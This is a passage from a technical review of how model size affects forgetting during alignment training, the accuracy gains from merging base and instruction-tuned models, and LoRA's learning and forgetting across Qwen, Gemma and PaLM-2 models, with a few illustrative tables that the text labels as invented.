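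Askell and colleagues saw small models do worse with only a long prompt and no fine-tuning. Some of the alignment tax in small models may therefore come from the difficulty of playing the assistant and doing the task at once. Limiting how far the weights move would not necessarily reduce this part of the tax.

The same trend is weaker in more recent models. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting by counting the questions that a model stopped answering correctly. They found that larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, but only marginally less after further pretraining on code or mathematics. After large-scale reasoning training of models that were already instruction-tuned, no single factor, including size, explained the results well.

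Guessing could explain part of this trend, because the team's correction leaves more noise in the results of models that have to guess more often. On a four-option test, an unchanged model that guesses afresh each time will appear to have forgotten 4.7% of the questions if it can answer half of them correctly without guessing, but only 1.7% if it can answer 90%.

The same noise inflates backward transfer, the share of questions that go from wrong to right, so both measures could seem to shrink as models grow. Harmon and colleagues report in their summary of instruction tuning that both fell with size, but in one passage of the main text they write that backward transfer rose.

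Harmon and colleagues also cite a contrary result. According to their summary, Luo and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* (2025) that larger models lost more domain knowledge and reasoning ability, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU. Continual fine-tuning trains a model on one task after another, so losses can build up over several rounds. Harmon and colleagues instead compared released models with the versions they were trained from, one stage at a time.

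The measures differ as well, since Luo and colleagues compared overall accuracy before and after training. These invented figures show how each team could be right by its own measure:

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Large | 8% | 3% | 5 points |

The large model forgets fewer answers, but its accuracy falls further because it gains fewer new ones. A large model also starts with more correct answers that it could forget. On a four-option test, a model that scores 40% answers only about 20% of the questions correctly without guessing, while one that scores 80% answers about 73%. If each model forgets the answers to 5% of the questions, the first loses a quarter of the answers it had without guessing, and the second loses only about 7%.

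Pretraining length complicates comparisons between model sizes. If a developer trains every model in a family on similar amounts of text, the smallest will be the most overtrained. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so a small model may forget more because of its training history as well as its size.

### Accuracy gains from merging

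Hu and colleagues claim that merging base and instruction-tuned models becomes much more effective as models grow. Their main evidence is MMLU-Pro accuracy in the Gemma-3 family, where the best merge beat the instruction-tuned model only marginally at small sizes but by more than 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters.

Their full results make it possible to test this claim on other models and against a stricter baseline. The table covers the SLERP merges on MMLU-Pro, with changes in percentage points. The "better parent" is the base or instruction-tuned model, whichever scored higher.

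| Model | Effect of alignment training | Best merge against instruction-tuned model | Best merge against better parent | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +1.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −2.5 | +4.4 | +1.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.6 | +4.1 | +2.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +5.1 | +5.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +2.8 | +2.3 | 0.7 |
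| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

In Gemma, merging yields larger gains in larger models, and much of this trend comes from how alignment training affected each model. On this test, alignment training made the two largest models worse and the smaller ones better, so only those two had lost accuracy that merging could restore. The gain over the aligned model rises with size from 0.8 points to over 4, but the gain over the better of the two merged models rises only from 0.8 to 2.5.

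The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, provides very little evidence about merging, because a merge could not recover knowledge that neither parent had. The base version scored 11.2% on questions with up to ten options, where guessing alone would give about 10%. After the usual correction for guessing, the score was roughly 1% before alignment training and 5% afterward.

The Qwen models do not follow the Gemma trend, since the largest gain was in the middle of the size range. That gain also looks suspicious, because the 3-billion-parameter model's score climbed steadily from 32.1% at λ = 0 to 37.8% at λ = 0.9, then dropped to 32.8% for the instruction-tuned model itself. A difference in prompt format between the merged and instruction-tuned models could produce such a drop, and might also explain some odd jumps in the MATH and ToxiGen scores. Gemma-3-12B's score had no sudden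 drop and fell smoothly as λ rose from 0.9 to 1.1, so its gain is probably real.

Other benchmarks give the claim limited support. On GPQA, the best merges of the three Gemma models beat their instruction-tuned parents by 1.1, 2.1 and 1.9 points, in order of size. The smallest Qwen model gained the most, 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 and 2.3 for the larger two. On BBH, no SLERP merge of the 4- or 12-billion-parameter Gemma matched its instruction-tuned parent, and the best merge of the largest Gemma gained only 0.4 points. Differences of a point or two on GPQA are within the noise, particularly after choosing the best of nine merges.

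Hu and colleagues also report that the best λ settles at around 0.4 to 0.5 in larger models, which would make λ easier to choose in advance. On MMLU-Pro, however, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma already had its best score at 0.4. On GPQA, the best value kept rising as the Gemma models grew, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.7.

The curves for small models may look less stable partly because of how the team plotted them. The team rescaled each model's accuracy to run from 0 to 1, which magnifies small fluctuations in a model whose score barely changes. In the original units, the 4-billion-parameter model's curve is smooth until the last step. Using λ = 0.5 instead of the best value lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at most 0.4 points in the Gemma and Qwen models, except for the doubtful 3-billion-parameter Qwen, whose score fell by 1.5 points. The choice of λ therefore matters less for accuracy than the changes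 in its best value suggest.

### Merging specialists at larger scales

The largest study of merging and model size, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), is about combining skills. It used Google's PaLM-2 at 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers trained specialists from both the base model and an instruction-tuned version, one for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. They then merged two, four, six or eight specialists by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, or DARE with TIES. They repeated each setting with three random selections of specialists, for a total of 384 merges.

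Larger models merged better with few exceptions, as measured by the merged model's score divided by the specialist's score on the same task. Merging also worked much better when the specialists were trained from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model. With task arithmetic at 8 billion parameters, the ratio for specialists trained from the base model fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. For those trained from the instruction-tuned model, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. At 64 billion parameters, all four merging methods gave similar results for specialists trained from the instruction-tuned model, so plain averaging would have been enough.

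Yadav and colleagues suggest that larger and better-trained starting models lie in flatter regions of the loss, where averaging does less harm. However, their measure also counts what the starting model could already do. The invented scores below show why this favors large models.

| Model | Starting model | Specialist | Merged model | Merged score ÷ specialist score | Share of training gain kept |
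|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 60 | 44 | 0.73 | 60% |
| Large | 70 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 20% |

The large model has the better ratio even though merging erased most of what its specialist had learned. Instruction-tuned starting models have the same advantage over base models because they already do well on many tasks before specialist training.

The team also tested the merged models on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on, which is closer to a test of forgetting. Most merged models beat their starting model on these tasks. The gain was about 30% for the 64-billion-parameter base model, which the team attributes to that model's poor performance without examples. At 24 billion parameters and above, merging more than six specialists trained from the instruction-tuned versions produced models that beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task.

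These results show that merging many specialists can preserve or improve general ability. Measuring how much forgetting the merge repaired would still require comparing the merged model with the individual specialists on the same unfamiliar tasks. Merging eight specialists also differs from interpolating between one aligned model and its base model.

### What an equal merge restores and what it costs

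In Hu and colleagues' models, the share of the training gain that merging kept shows a clearer effect of size than the best accuracy does. The next table uses their SLERP merges at λ = 0.5. The first percentage column gives the share of the rise in MMLU-Pro calibration error that merging removed, and the other two give the shares of the improvement from alignment training that it kept.

| Model | Rise in calibration error removed | IFEval improvement kept | MATH improvement kept |
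|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60% | 29% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53% | 49% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59% | 52% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 50% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 52% | 23% |

Model size made little difference to the share of calibration loss that merging repaired, although the two families differed. It had a much larger effect on how much of the improvement in instruction following and mathematics the models kept after merging. In both families, the smallest model in the table kept the least and the largest kept the most. A gentler merge (λ = 0.9) gave a similar result for Gemma, lowering the IFEval score by 9.6 points in the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.9 in the 12-billion one and 3.0 in the 27-billion one.

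After alignment training, Gemma's calibration error on MMLU-Pro was highest in the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and fell with each increase in size. Merging reduced the error by a larger absolute amount in this model than in the two larger ones, but only because it had more error to begin with. Merging also undid more of its alignment training, so the trade-off was no better than in the larger models.

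This evidence covers only three sizes in each family, and the possible difference in prompt format could distort the shares for IFEval and MATH. If the prompts did differ, the mismatch may have lowered small models' scores more, because small models are less likely to handle an unfamiliar format well.

### The same rank at different widths

With LoRA, size matters partly because the same rank covers a larger part of a small model. For a d × d weight matrix, LoRA at rank r trains two matrices with d × r entries each, so its share of the original number of parameters is

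2dr / d² = 2r / d.

The share falls as the matrix gets wider:

| Width d | Share trained at rank 16 | Rank that trains 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 3.1% | 4 |
| 2048 | 1.6% | 8 |
| 4096 | 0.8% | 16 |
| 8192 | 0.4% | 32 |

A fixed rank restricts a small model less. At width 1024, rank 16 lets the update use 1 in 64 of the possible directions, compared with 1 in 256 at width 4096. Rank is only a rough guide to forgetting, so using rank 16 at every size does not necessarily give the small model the weakest protection. Sawada and Goyal reduced forgetting by spreading LoRA's update over more directions, and LoRA does not limit the size of the change at any width.

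The width of the individual matrices matters here, rather than the size of the whole model. O'Neill and colleagues included mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks and use only a few of them for each token. At rank 64, LoRA trained 3.1% of the parameters in the ordinary Qwen3-8B model, but 8.4% in a 30-billion-parameter mixture and 11.2% in an 80-billion-parameter one. The share was greater in the larger models because LoRA added matrices to every subnetwork.

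At the same rank, LoRA trains a larger share of the parameters in a small matrix than in a large one, but fewer parameters in total. It trains a quarter as many for a 1024 × 1024 matrix as for a 4096 × 4096 one. If a task requires storing a fixed amount of new information, a small model therefore has less room for it, and lowering the rank to protect its old abilities could make it learn noticeably less.

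### Learning with LoRA from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters

O'Neill and colleagues measured how the loss after fine-tuning changes with size. They trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on each of their four customer datasets, using the same settings at every size, and fitted the curve

loss = floor + A × N^(−α).

N is the number of parameters, the floor is the loss approached as N grows without limit, and the exponent α (a different quantity from LoRA's scaling constant) controls how quickly the loss falls toward that floor. The exponent was between 0.31 and 0.40 for LoRA and between 0.40 and 0.51 for full fine-tuning. Doubling the number of parameters therefore removed about 19% to 24% of the loss above the floor with LoRA, and 24% to 30% with full fine-tuning. These exponents are uncertain because each curve includes only six model sizes.

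Three mixture-of-experts models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, fitted the same curves when the team measured each model's size as the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts. The 30.5-billion-parameter model uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token, so it behaved like a dense model of about √(30.5 × 3.3) = 10 billion. The largest behaved like a dense model of about 72 billion, well beyond the range the team used to fit the curves.

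The average gap in loss between LoRA and full fine-tuning narrowed from 0.008 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. A gap of 0.008 is a difference of less than 1% in perplexity. O'Neill and colleagues interpret the narrowing as LoRA catching up as models grow, but this is hard to reconcile with the steeper curve for full fine-tuning, which would normally widen its lead.

The learning rates may explain the puzzle. Using one rate for each method at every model size, instead of the best rate tested, raised the loss by an average of 0.0048 for full fine-tuning but only 0.0008 for LoRA. The first figure is almost as large as the change in the gap. Differences this small are weak evidence that LoRA suits either small or large models better.

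*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that size helps learning, though unevenly. The researchers used LoRA, with settings tuned for each model size, to teach Qwen3 models the contents of recent research papers, then asked the models questions about them. Scores rose considerably from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and from 8 to 14 billion, but hardly changed from 1.7 to 8 billion. Larger models may also be better at answering questions about whatever they have learned, so the scores do not isolate LoRA's capacity to store information.

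### Forgetting with LoRA in small and large models

Developers cannot infer how much a model of a given size has forgotten from how well it learned. O'Neill and colleagues compared instruction following under LoRA and full fine-tuning only in models of about 8 billion parameters, where both methods reduced it by similar amounts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with just one of the two methods, so their results cannot show whether LoRA protects a small model better than full fine-tuning does.

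Other experiments offer at most weak evidence that LoRA works less well in small models, because their tasks, data and starting models changed along with the size. At 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA gave no overall protection against forgetting in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* and a poor trade-off in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training. Refusal training with LoRA went well in models of 7 billion parameters or more.

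A fair comparison would use several sizes from one model family and measure forgetting at equal levels of learning. It would also need two sets of LoRA runs, one with the same rank at every size and one with the same share of trainable parameters. If LoRA protected large models better in the first set but not in the second, the difference would come from the width of the matrices. Choosing LoRA's learning rate should be fairly easy, because O'Neill and colleagues found that 10⁻³ was close to the best value for models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At higher rates, the larger models became unstable first.

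When a remedy is compared with full fine-tuning, the full fine-tuning baseline should include early stopping, especially for small models. Trained on the same 5,000 examples, Qwen3-1.7B overfitted more than the 8-billion-parameter models. Its held-out loss reached its lowest point early and then rose faster. A remedy tested only after eight epochs could look unusually helpful for the small model, even though stopping ordinary training after two epochs would have avoided much of the damage.
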